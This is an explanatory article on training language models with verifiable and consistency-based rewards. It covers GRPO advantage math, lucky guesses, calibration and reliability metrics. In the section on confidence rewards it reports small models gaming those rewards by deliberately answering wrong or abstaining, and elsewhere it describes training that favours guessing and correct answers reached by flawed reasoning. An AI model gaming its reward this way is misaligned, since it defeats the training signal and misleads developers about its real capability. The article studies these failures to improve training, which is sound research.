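# Answer consistency as a training reward for language-model reasoning, and when it misleads

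## How language models are trained by sampling and scoring their own answers

Answer consistency is the degree to which a language model gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. Researchers first used it to get better answers from models that were already trained, by sampling many responses and taking the most common answer. They now also use it as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce high-scoring ones. The reward can improve a model's reasoning or entrench its mistakes, depending on what the training compares the samples with.

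*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) includes three responses from PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, to a word problem from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths questions. Henry cycles 60 miles, stopping first after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end. How far does he travel between the two stops? In one response, the model subtracted 20 from 60, left out the second stop and got 40. In another, it computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. In the third, it placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, also getting 25, which is correct.

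The same model with the same weights wrote all three. It could do so because a language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token is chosen at random. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the software draws the next token according to those probabilities.

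A setting called temperature, T, controls how often the draw departs from the most probable token. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at T = 1, they have about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5, and the first token's probability approaches 1 as T approaches zero. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it produced the wrong answer, 40, on Henry's trip. The two correct responses came from sampling at T = 0.7 among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Small early differences can change the answer because each token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Once the model has written that Henry "traveled 60 − 20", it is very likely to answer 40.

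### Scoring a rollout

A rollout is one complete response sampled from the model, made up of a chain of thought (the step-by-step working) and a final answer. Training on rollouts requires scoring them, which a verifier can do automatically for mathematics and programming. A verifier is a program or model that checks a final answer against a known correct one, or runs tests on code.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, is training in which a verifier supplies the score. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), an openly documented training recipe from the Allen Institute for AI. Its verifier for GSM8K extracts the final number in the response and compares it with the correct one. For MATH, a set of competition problems, it looks for the answer in three different formats, because models often did not follow the format shown in their examples. In evaluations this looser matching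 sometimes raised scores by as much as 10 points, so even an exact-match check depends partly on how it is written. *Tulu 3* gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, while most later work gives 1 or 0. Its 8-billion-parameter model rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, while its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5%, where there was little room to improve.

RLVR trains a model to raise its pass rate, the probability that a fresh rollout for a given prompt ends in the correct answer. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) write the training objective as the pass rate averaged over the prompts. The pass rate has to be estimated from samples. If 4 of a model's 16 rollouts for a prompt are correct, the estimate is 0.25. The chain of thought affects the objective only through the answer it leads to.

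### From scores to an update

Training runs in a loop. The current model samples rollouts for a batch of prompts, the verifier scores them, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, and the adjusted model samples the next batch. The adjustment depends on each rollout's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the average for its prompt. It makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Because the average is lower for hard prompts, a correct answer to a hard prompt, which may contain something worth learning, gets a larger advantage than a correct answer to an easy one.

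An older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), estimates that average with a second network, the value model, which is usually about as large as the model being trained. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the value model. GRPO samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. This saves memory and avoids having to predict the final reward from a partial response. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025) points out that this prediction is difficult because a long chain of thought may later revise or contradict its early steps.

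The GRPO advantage of a rollout is:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts in a group are correct, and correct rollouts get a reward of 1 while incorrect ones get 0. The group mean is 4/16 = 0.25. The variance is the average squared distance from that mean, (4 × 0.75² + 12 × 0.25²) / 16 = 0.1875. The standard deviation is the square root of the variance, about 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each incorrect one gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. The 16 advantages add up to zero.

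With rewards of 0 and 1, everything depends on q, the fraction of the group that is correct. A correct rollout receives √((1 − q)/q) and an incorrect one −√(q/(1 − q)). In a group of 16 this gives:

| Correct rollouts | Advantage of each correct rollout | Advantage of each incorrect rollout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |

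The rarer outcome in a group gets the larger push. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation, which is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong and so inflates the advantage. A single correct answer to a hard prompt therefore gets more than twice the push that each of four correct answers would get, even if the model reached it by luck and would often fail to reach it again.

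GRPO also applies a single advantage to every token of a response, as *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains. Suppose a rollout on Henry's trip first arrives at 40, then accounts for the second stop and corrects the answer to 25. In the group with 4 correct rollouts, the tokens of both the mistake and the correction get an advantage of +1.73. In an incorrect rollout from that group, a sound first half gets the same −0.58 as the later mistake. Some of this noise averages out over many rollouts, because useful steps appear more often in correct responses than in incorrect ones, but it remains within a single group.

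If all 16 rollouts are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean. The numerator and the standard deviation are then both zero, which leaves the formula undefined. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) follows common practice and sets the advantage to zero. Such a group gives the model no reward-driven signal, although sampling it took as much compute as sampling any other group. This happens often on hard prompts. With a pass rate of 5%, the chance that 16 independent rollouts all fail is 0.95¹⁶, or about 44%. With a pass rate of 25%, it is only 1%.

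### Choosing an answer by majority vote

Repeated sampling can also be used without training the model. The method that Wang and colleagues named self-consistency prompts a model to reason step by step, samples several responses instead of a single greedy one, and returns the most common final answer. The vote counts only the final answers, not the reasoning that led to them. In the problem about Henry's trip, the two sampled responses that reached 25 would outvote the greedy response's 40.

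The method relies on the hypothesis that correct chains of thought lead to the same answer even when they take different routes, while mistaken ones tend to lead to many different answers. Results for PaLM-540B on GSM8K supported this hypothesis well. Voting over 40 samples raised accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%, and the share of samples that agreed with the winning answer closely tracked accuracy, so low agreement could serve as a warning that the answer might be wrong.

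A vote can only pick from answers the model already produces, and weaker models gained less from it. With the vote, UL2, an open model with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3% on GSM8K. On a puzzle that asks for the last letters of several words, it scored zero with or without the vote.

*Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking* (Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues, 2026) reports that self-consistency is still the most widely used way to select among parallel samples. It also finds that the correct answer is often among the samples but loses the vote. In one example, the question was who wrote the novel *Intensity*. Of 99 samples, 47 named Stephen King and 42 named Dean Koontz, the correct answer. Most of the errors were the same wrong answer, so more samples would probably not have helped.

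Wang and colleagues suggested that their method could generate better data for fine-tuning, and later researchers trained models on majority answers, usually for one round or a few. Shafayat and colleagues then made the vote part of the reinforcement-learning loop. At every step, they sample new rollouts from the current model and reward those whose final answer matches the most common one.

### Two questions that repeated sampling can answer

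Training methods built on repeated sampling fall into two families, according to whether anyone has supplied a correct answer.

When the correct answer is known, the verifier can identify which rollouts reached it, but it gives a guess the same score as sound reasoning. Sampling again can help separate the two by showing whether the model reaches the correct answer repeatedly.

When no correct answer is on file, training can reward agreement among the samples instead, but agreement may not be a reliable substitute for correctness. This method depends much more on the samples, because they are used to choose the target answer as well as to measure the model against it. If nine of the 16 rollouts on Henry's trip had answered 40, a vote would have made 40 the target, and the four correct rollouts would have received a negative advantage. Scoring against a known answer can also misjudge how sound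 the reasoning is, but it would not reward rollouts for answering 40.

When the answer is known, methods often resample only part of a rollout. They cut off a chain of thought and keep the part before the cut, called the prefix. The model then samples a continuation from the prefix through to a new final answer. Several continuations sampled this way to judge the original rollout are nested rollouts. Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues at NVIDIA (2026) use them in *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*. They sample 16 rollouts per prompt, keep the first 90% of each chain of thought, and sample eight continuations from each prefix.

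The result is a tree. The prompt is the root, and each of the 16 rollouts is a branch that ends in its original final answer. Nine tenths of the way through the thinking on each branch, eight new continuations split off, and each ends in its own final answer. The verifier can check all 16 original answers and all 128 new ones. The share of correct answers among the eight continuations on one branch estimates the prefix value, the probability that a continuation from that prefix ends in the correct answer. If the cut moves back to the start of the chain of thought, only the prompt remains, and the prefix value is the pass rate.

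Short twigs limit the extra computation. For a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens, eight continuations that each rewrite the last tenth add roughly 8,000 tokens, plus the written-out answers. Qian and colleagues put the total at about twice the usual computation for sampling. Sampling 128 complete rollouts for each prompt would yield as many new answers but take eight times the usual computation. This saving matters because sampling is already the slow part of training. In *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026) cite measurements in which sampling takes from 70% to over 90% of a training step's time, though it took 49% and 58% in their own runs.

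Suppose two branches of the tree both end in 25. All eight twigs on the first branch also reach 25, but only three of the eight on the second do. Ordinary GRPO gives both branches a reward of 1 and every token in them the same positive advantage. The prefix value, calculated from the twigs, is 1.0 for the first branch and 0.375 for the second.

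## What a reward based on one sampled answer gets wrong

With a single-answer reward, the second branch gets full credit for reasoning that reached 25 only three times in eight. The reward can also penalize sound reasoning. Suppose a third branch correctly places the second stop at mile 45, then makes a mistake in the last subtraction and answers 35. Seven of eight new endings from the same working might reach 25, but the original rollout still scores 0, and GRPO penalizes its sound working along with the mistake.

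### How many correct answers are lucky

A lucky answer is a correct final answer that the model would often fail to reach again from the same reasoning. Bayes' rule gives the share of correct answers that are lucky. Let s be the share of chains of thought that are sound, a the chance that a sound one ends in the correct answer, and g the chance that an unsound one does:

lucky share = (1 − s) × g / (s × a + (1 − s) × g)

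Suppose that 10% of a model's chains of thought on a hard problem are sound and reach the correct answer 95% of the time, while the rest are guesses that are right 5% of the time. Sound reasoning then produces a correct answer in 9.5% of rollouts, and guessing does in 4.5%. The pass rate is 14%, and 32% of the correct answers (4.5/14) are lucky guesses. If the problem has four options and guesses are right 25% of the time, guessing produces a correct answer in 22.5% of rollouts, and 70% of the correct answers are lucky guesses.

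| Share of chains of thought that are sound | Lucky share, guesses right 5% of the time | Lucky share, guesses right 25% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 32% | 70% |
| 30% | 11% | 38% |
| 50% | 5% | 21% |
| 80% | 1% | 6% |

Luck is therefore most common on the problems the model finds hardest, and GRPO also reinforces each correct rollout most strongly on those problems.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the Outcome Reward-based RL Training of MLLMs with Self-Consistency Sampling*, write the share in the same form. They also tested the assumption that sound reasoning nearly always succeeds. From each of six benchmarks, they picked 100 questions that a model had solved with correct reasoning, deleted only the final answer from each response, and had the model finish the response four times. The model gave an average of 1.0 to 1.1 different answers per question. The test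 was easy because each response still contained all the working.

### Resampling the last tenth of the reasoning

Real chains of thought are often somewhere between sound reasoning and a guess. Qian and colleagues measured how far the original answer could be trusted in such cases. They collected rollouts on DAPO, a public set of about 17,000 maths problems, from two 30-billion-parameter reasoning models, Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking. They kept the first 90% of each chain of thought, sampled new endings and checked the answers. Their verifier is nearly perfect on these problems, so its mistakes explain little of what they found.

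For short, correct rollouts on hard problems, the new endings were correct only 74% of the time on average. We can't infer from this average that a quarter of the originals were guesses, because every prefix might have led to the correct answer 74% of the time, or about three quarters of them might have always led to it and the rest never. Many incorrect rollouts contained reasoning that often led to the correct answer when the model finished it again.

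The new endings disagreed most with the original result when the rollout was short, at every difficulty level and for both correct and incorrect rollouts. This is a problem for training that rewards brevity, which developers use to save computation. One such method compares the lengths of the correct rollouts for a prompt and favours the shorter ones. If three rollouts derive the answer in 10,000 tokens each and a fourth guesses it correctly after 3,000, the guess gets the highest reward.

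Qian and colleagues suspect that rewarding lucky answers is why length rewards often reduce accuracy. They cite the developers of Kimi K2.5, who found that a model trained under token budgets failed to use extra tokens to solve hard problems. That failure may have a different cause, though, since a model trained to give only short responses may not have learned to use long ones.

### Questions with few possible answers

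Wang, Xu and colleagues found that training a model on open-ended questions from Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, raised accuracy by 12.0%, while training on multiple-choice questions raised it by only 5.6%. After multiple-choice training, the model often wrote an incorrect rationale and still picked the right option. They also took 100 correct answers by Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that accepts both images and text, from each of six benchmarks and checked the reasoning by hand. On average, 25 of the 100 had flawed reasoning, with 11 on ScienceQA and 64 on MathVision. Their remedy, Self-Consistency Sampling, adds a reward for reaching the same answer from a shortened chain of thought.

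GRPO can amplify this kind of luck. With four options and 16 rollouts, random guessing would produce four correct answers on average. A group with only one correct answer has done worse than chance, yet its correct rollout gets the largest possible advantage, +3.87. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (Wang, Basu and colleagues, 2026) found that models can also benefit from lucky guesses on open-ended problems. About 56% of the 7,399 problems analysed from the MATH training set have answers from a small set, such as whole numbers between −10 and 10, and always answering "2" would score 2.69%.

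Blind guessing is still a minor problem on MATH. Weighting the reported hit rates by the number of problems of each type gives an average of about 1.5%. The reported score of 20.6% for picking at random from the ten most common answers cannot be right, since no random pick can beat the best single answer on average. The figure seems to be the share of problems whose answer is one of the ten.

To remove the amplification, Wang, Basu and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same size of advantage, however rare correct answers were in its group. For a model with half a billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 34.2% with GRPO to 36.6%, with large gains on two multiple-choice tests. But DAPO (here a variant of GRPO, not the problem set of the same name) reached 36.3% and did about as well on those two tests, though it wasn't designed to remove guessing. The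 gains are therefore weak evidence that rewarding guesses had lowered accuracy with GRPO.

The number of options may matter less than it seems. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, trained two models on the same questions with different numbers of options, then tested both on ten-option questions. They also varied how tempting the wrong options were, measured by how often a model chose them.

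| Training questions | Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy | Qwen2-7B, accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two options, least tempting wrong one | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Two options, random wrong one | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Two options, most tempting wrong one | 53.2% | 47.0% |
| Four options | 56.2% | 48.6% |
| Ten options | 58.6% | 50.1% |
| Two options, expanded to ten by the model itself | 56.1% | 50.7% |

A blind guess is right half the time in all three two-option versions, but Qwen2-7B scored seven points lower when the wrong option was easy to dismiss. A model can eliminate such an option without working out the answer. Guo and colleagues also found that models did best when the training and test questions had the same number of options. This could explain part of the advantage of training on ten options. It also complicates the Geometry3K comparison, because a change of format can affect results for reasons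 unrelated to luck.

### Guessing instead of abstaining

A reward of 0 or 1 does not encourage a model to answer "I don't know." That answer scores 0, the same as a wrong one, so a guess with even a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected reward.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) measured how training with a 0/1 reward affects calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the model often lacked information it needed. Training raised accuracy from 39.7% to 63.0%. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.53 to 0.37 on HotpotQA but rose from 0.40 to 0.46 across six other datasets.

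The improvement on HotpotQA came from more correct answers, not better-calibrated confidence. The model had an error of 0.37 at 63% accuracy, the same as if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its stated confidence was also no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Damani and colleagues then had the model state a confidence q, between 0 and 1, and changed the reward:

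reward = c − (q − c)², where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one

If an answer has a 30% chance of being right, a model that states a confidence of 0.3 gets an average reward of 0.09, while one that states 0.9 gets −0.27. The model can still guess, but it gets the highest average reward by stating how likely its guess is to be right. On HotpotQA, the calibration error fell to 0.03 and accuracy was almost unchanged, at 62.1%. On the other datasets, the error fell to 0.21.

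Another approach penalizes wrong answers. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual form, which gives a positive reward for a correct answer, zero for abstaining and a fixed penalty λ for a wrong answer. If the reward for a correct answer is 1 and the model has probability p of being correct, the average reward for answering is p − λ(1 − p). This is better than abstaining only when p is above λ/(1 + λ), so a penalty of 1 sets the threshold at 50% and a penalty of 3 sets it at 75%. In practice, a model may estimate p poorly or fail to learn to abstain below the threshold.

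Both approaches can fail during training. If all 16 rollouts in a group abstain, their rewards are equal and GRPO gets no learning signal. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives such problems mathematically and notes that several earlier teams had encountered them, including an "abstention trap". Confidence rewards can fail if they give too much weight to calibration, because a model can easily state the right confidence for an answer that is certain to be wrong. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), small Qwen and Gemma models exploited some of these rewards by deliberately answering incorrectly, mostly by abstaining.

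### Correct answers with flawed reasoning

A model can also reach a correct answer through plainly wrong reasoning. One problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, concerns a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. Qwen2.5-32B assumed that the rhombus was a square, put the intersection of its diagonals in the wrong place, and arrived at 480, the correct answer. A verifier would give this rollout full reward.

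Counting correct answers can mislead, as Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) show in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. The common measure Pass@K is the probability that at least one of K rollouts ends in the correct answer. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a rollout only if its chain of thought is also correct. In their example, 8 of 64 rollouts reach the correct answer but only 2 do so by correct reasoning, so Pass@1 is 12.5% and CoT-Pass@1 is 3.1%.

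They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, the same model after RLVR, with K up to 1,024. On Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as K grew. Other researchers had taken this pattern to mean that RLVR only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead at every K on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems. Its lead was less clear on two easier benchmarks, and it showed no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems.

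These results depend on the model used to judge the reasoning. Wen and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to look for errors in each chain of thought. It checked each one three times, and they reported results for accepting the reasoning if any check passed it, if most did, or only if all did. They also examined some of the hardest cases by hand, focusing on correct answers that the original model had reached by flawed reasoning.

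The paper reports that in every difficult case, at least one of the three rules gave the correct classification. This is a weaker check than it may seem. Whenever the three verdicts disagree, the "any" rule accepts the reasoning and the "all" rule rejects it, so one of them must be right, and the check can fail only when all three verdicts are wrong. Repeating the judgment also helps less if the judge tends to miss the same error each time. An error rate from a random sample marked by mathematicians would be more informative. Even so, the trained model scored well under the strictest rule, which makes it less likely that a lenient judge created the gap.

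### Noise or lasting harm

The CoT-Pass@K results suggest that a model can learn to reason better from single-answer rewards, even though luck affects those rewards. This is statistically plausible because each rollout's reward is 1 with a probability equal to the pass rate, which makes a single reward an unbiased estimate of the pass rate. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Kim, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) gives the variance of the mean over N rollouts as p(1 − p)/N, where p is the pass rate. With a pass rate of 25%, the typical error is about 11 percentage points for 16 rollouts and about 4 for 128.

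The same reasoning applies to a prefix. Its original ending is one random sample from the endings the model might have written. Over many rollouts, the excess credit for lucky answers equals the excess blame for unlucky ones. The 74% figure is consistent with this because it covers only correct rollouts and leaves out the incorrect rollouts with good prefixes, which receive the offsetting blame.

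Wen and colleagues proved a related result for GRPO. If correct reasoning leads to the correct answer more often than incorrect reasoning does, and the group is large, correct reasoning gets a positive advantage on average and incorrect reasoning a negative one. In the first Bayes example, where guesses succeed 5% of the time, the average advantage is +2.33 for a sound chain of thought and −0.26 for an unsound one. A lucky guess still gets +2.48, but the 19 out of 20 guesses that fail get −0.40 each. With four options, the averages keep their signs but shrink to +1.35 and −0.15.

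On this view, lucky answers do harm by adding noise and misplacing credit in a training run of limited length, and that length can be short. In the experiments by Qian and colleagues, ordinary GRPO reached its best accuracy after 30 to 45 steps of 128 prompts each. That is at most 5,760 groups of rollouts, so luck has to average out mostly across different problems rather than over repeated attempts at the same one.

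Averaging over more rollouts cannot fix every problem, however. The theorem treats all incorrect reasoning as one category, but some shortcuts produce correct answers more often than others. In the four-option example, the pass rate is 32%. A habit of dismissing two options on superficial grounds and guessing between the other two might succeed half the time. Its average advantage would be +0.39, and more rollouts would only reinforce it more reliably. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that training could strengthen biases that happen to produce correct answers. More rollouts also would not discourage guessing instead of abstaining, because guessing raises the pass rate.

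If correct answers reached by luck or flawed reasoning mainly add noise, their share of all correct answers should fall as the model improves, and less noisy reward estimates should remove most of the damage. If they cause lasting harm, their share would stay level or grow, and a gap in performance would remain after training levels off.

Studies disagree on whether flawed reasoning becomes less common among correct answers during training. When Wen and colleagues repeated the DAPO training, the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose steadily, although many still had flawed reasoning after 180 steps. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same problems, but the share of correct rollouts with flawed reasoning stayed near 30% while accuracy rose. When they penalized those rollouts, the model improved more slowly at first but ended with higher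 scores on AIME 2024. This suggests that flawed solutions help a weak model improve early in training but limit its progress later. The two teams used different models and judges, and either difference might explain the conflicting results.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, tested whether a model's answer depended on its written reasoning. They cut off chains of thought at successive points and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. After RLVR, the answer depended less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks. On tasks where dependence ended up very low, training the model to answer directly worked about as well. The reward had improved accuracy on those tasks without making the model use its written reasoning. This change is lasting, but not necessarily harmful if the task never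 needed the reasoning.

Experiments that reduce the noise have also had mixed results. Kim and colleagues combined each prompt's current results with discounted results from earlier passes through the data, which made their estimate slightly biased but steadier. Average accuracy on six maths benchmarks rose by 3.4 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 2.3 points for an 8-billion-parameter one. Qian and colleagues instead raised the number of rollouts per prompt from 16 to 128, and scores fell in eight of ten comparisons. Each model had probably already trained heavily on one of the two datasets, leaving less room for any method to help.

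A more decisive experiment would train several copies of one model, half on single-answer rewards and half on rewards averaged over resampled endings, with equal computation for both halves, until neither improved further. The researchers would then resample the endings of correct answers to new problems. If the models trained on single answers had caught up in both accuracy and repeatability, lucky answers would only have slowed their training.

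## Measuring how reliably a model repeats a correct answer

Average accuracy doesn't show whether a model repeats its correct answers. Suppose two models each get half of all attempts right. One has a pass rate of 0.5 on every problem, while the other always solves the same half of the problems and never solves the rest. Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) use this pair in *Beyond Pass@k* to show that models with the same average can differ greatly in reliability. Several measures distinguish the two models, but they don't all rank the same one higher.

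### Pass@k, pass^k and Cover@τ

For a single prompt with pass rate p, the two most common measures are:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Pass^k is the probability that all k independent rollouts are correct, so it falls as k grows. Pass@k is the probability that at least one is correct, which rises with k. If a model answers a problem correctly 25% of the time, its pass^4 is 0.4% and its pass@4 is 68%.

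Pass@k suits tasks where a verifier can pick out the attempt that worked, such as coding problems with tests, while pass^k suits tasks where every attempt must succeed, such as changing a customer's booking. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) traces pass^k to τ-bench, a 2024 benchmark for AI agents that use tools while interacting with a user.

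Cover@τ, which Dragoi and colleagues introduced, is the share of problems with a pass rate of at least τ. Cover@0.8, for example, is the share of problems that a model solves at least 80% of the time. An earlier measure, G-Pass@k, is the probability that at least a fraction τ of k attempts are correct. It equals pass^k when τ is 1 and pass@k when τ is low enough to require only one success.

| Measure | Coin-flip model | All-or-nothing model |
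| --- | --- | --- |
| Average accuracy (pass@1) | 50% | 50% |
| pass@5 | 96.9% | 50% |
| pass^5 | 3.1% | 50% |
| Cover@0.2 | 100% | 50% |
| Cover@0.8 | 0% | 50% |
| G-Pass@5, at least four of five correct | 18.8% | 50% |

For every k above 1, the coin-flip model scores higher on pass@k and the all-or-nothing model scores higher on pass^k. On Cover@τ, the coin-flip model scores higher at thresholds up to 0.5 and lower above that. Each score is calculated per problem and then averaged. Putting the all-or-nothing model's average accuracy into the formula for pass^5 would give 3.1% instead of the correct 50%.

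All of these measures depend on how pass rates are spread across the problems. Dragoi and colleagues prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all thresholds, with weight k(1 − τ)^(k−1) at threshold τ. A problem with pass rate p counts towards Cover@τ at every threshold up to p, and adding up the weights from 0 to p gives the problem's pass@k, 1 − (1 − p)^k. By the same argument, pass^k is a weighted average with weights kτ^(k−1). When k is 10, 89% of the weight falls on thresholds below 0.2 for pass@k and above 0.8 for pass^k. When k is 1, every threshold has equal weight and both measures equal average accuracy.

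Pass@k's emphasis on low thresholds makes it misleading when there are few possible answers. One set of probability problems in OMEGA, a collection of computer-generated maths questions, has only 30 different answers in its test set. A model that picked one of the 30 at random would solve 97% of the problems within 100 attempts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before further training, reached 100% with 8,192 attempts. On a harder version of the test, the same model did better than models trained with reinforcement learning when the number of attempts was large. Its Cover@τ was also strong at thresholds below 0.01, but was much lower at a threshold of 0.025.

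Cover@τ filters out lucky answers by requiring repeated success, which makes it easier to compute than CoT-Pass@K, which needs a judge of the reasoning. But it works only when the threshold is above the success rate of guessing. A model that guessed between two options on every problem would be right about half the time, so it would still score 100% on Cover@0.4.

### Estimating reliability from a few rollouts

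The true pass rate is unknown, so researchers estimate these measures from n rollouts, of which c are correct. The unbiased estimates, which are right on average, are:

pass@k: 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k: C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The formulas cover every possible set of k rollouts from the n. If 12 of 16 rollouts are correct, there are 1,820 possible sets of four. Of these, 495 contain only correct rollouts, so the estimate of pass^4 is 27.2%. Only one set contains no correct rollout, so the estimate of pass@4 is 99.9%.

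A simpler method is to put the observed pass rate into the formula, which gives 0.75⁴, or 31.6%, for pass^4. Milletarì and Kundu explain that this estimate is too high on average because it can count the same success more than once. For example, with two rollouts and a true pass rate of 0.5, pass^2 is 0.25. Both rollouts are correct a quarter of the time, which gives an estimate of 1. Exactly one is correct half of the time, which gives 0.25. The average estimate is 0.375. The unbiased formula gives 1 when both are correct and 0 otherwise, so its average is 0.25.

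An unbiased estimate can still be far off for a single problem. For a problem with a pass rate of 0.75, the true pass^4 is 32%, but Milletarì and Kundu's variance formula gives a typical error of 19 percentage points when estimating it from 16 rollouts. Cover@τ is also unreliable for problems with pass rates near τ. The same problem should not count towards Cover@0.8, but it will appear to qualify in 40% of groups of 16 rollouts. Averaging over many problems reduces random errors but does not remove this bias in Cover@τ.

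Unanimous results also prove less than they seem to. If all K rollouts fail, the pass rate might be zero or merely low. The chance of K failures in a row is (1 − p)^K. Setting this equal to α and solving for p gives an upper limit on the pass rate, with confidence 1 − α:

p ≤ 1 − α^(1/K)

*REIN* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the limits at 95% confidence for several group sizes. The limits for unanimous success follow by symmetry.

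| Rollouts | Highest plausible pass rate if all fail | Lowest plausible pass rate if all succeed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| 16 | 17.1% | 82.9% |
| 32 | 8.9% | 91.1% |
| 64 | 4.6% | 95.4% |

The same limits apply to the tree of continuations on Henry's trip. All eight new endings on one branch reached 25, giving an estimated prefix value of 1.0, but the true value could plausibly be as low as 0.69. A researcher would need 299 successes in a row to show with 95% confidence that a pass rate is at least 99%.

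Huang and colleagues calculated the limits because their method, REIN, rewards a model for saying "I don't know" when none of its 16 rollouts for a prompt is correct. REIN can therefore teach the model to abstain on a problem it would solve about one time in six. Larger groups of rollouts made this mistake less common. On GSM8K, increasing the group from 4 rollouts to 16 raised accuracy from 87.3% to 90.6% on the questions the model answered, and lowered the share it answered from 95.8% to 93.8%.

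More attempts per task cannot make up for having few tasks. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks of varying difficulty with 20 attempts at each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gave a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for average accuracy. The correct standard error for accuracy on new tasks was 7.3 points, because another set of 20 tasks might be easier or harder. Even unlimited attempts at the same tasks would have lowered it only to about 7.1 points. A comparison of two models on the same tasks can be more precise, because both are tested on the same mix of difficulty.

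### What training changes

Dragoi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with five reinforcement-learning algorithms: GRPO, PPO, GSPO, KL-Cov and GRPO-Unlikeliness. GSPO is a variant of GRPO that measures how much the model has changed over whole responses instead of single tokens. KL-Cov restrains the updates that most quickly reduce the variety of a model's responses. GRPO-Unlikeliness gives extra reward for correct responses to which the model assigned a low probability. In one experiment, they trained the models on two kinds of algebra problem and tested them on integration.

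| Training method | Average accuracy | Cover@0.2 | Cover@0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.7% | 55.7% | 39.7% |
| GRPO | 59.7% | 66.0% | 48.7% |
| KL-Cov | 58.6% | 62.0% | 56.3% |
| PPO | 57.9% | 60.0% | 55.7% |
| GSPO | 56.1% | 57.7% | 48.0% |
| GRPO-Unlikeliness | 44.0% | 51.7% | 34.0% |

GRPO had the highest average accuracy and solved the most problems at least 20% of the time, but it ranked third, behind KL-Cov and PPO, in the number of problems solved at least 80% of the time. The coverage figures are consistent with a test set of 300 problems, so KL-Cov's lead over PPO at the 80% threshold would be only two problems, which is too small to mean much. GRPO's deficit of about 23 problems is more substantial, though another training run might have changed it.

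On five OMEGA tasks, KL-Cov ranked first on every measure, so the choice of measure changed only the ranking of the other methods. Training with GRPO raised Cover@0.2 by about half, from 14.9% to 22.7%, but raised Cover@0.8 roughly elevenfold, from 1.1% to 12.0%. Most of the gain came from the model repeating answers that it had previously reached only some of the time.

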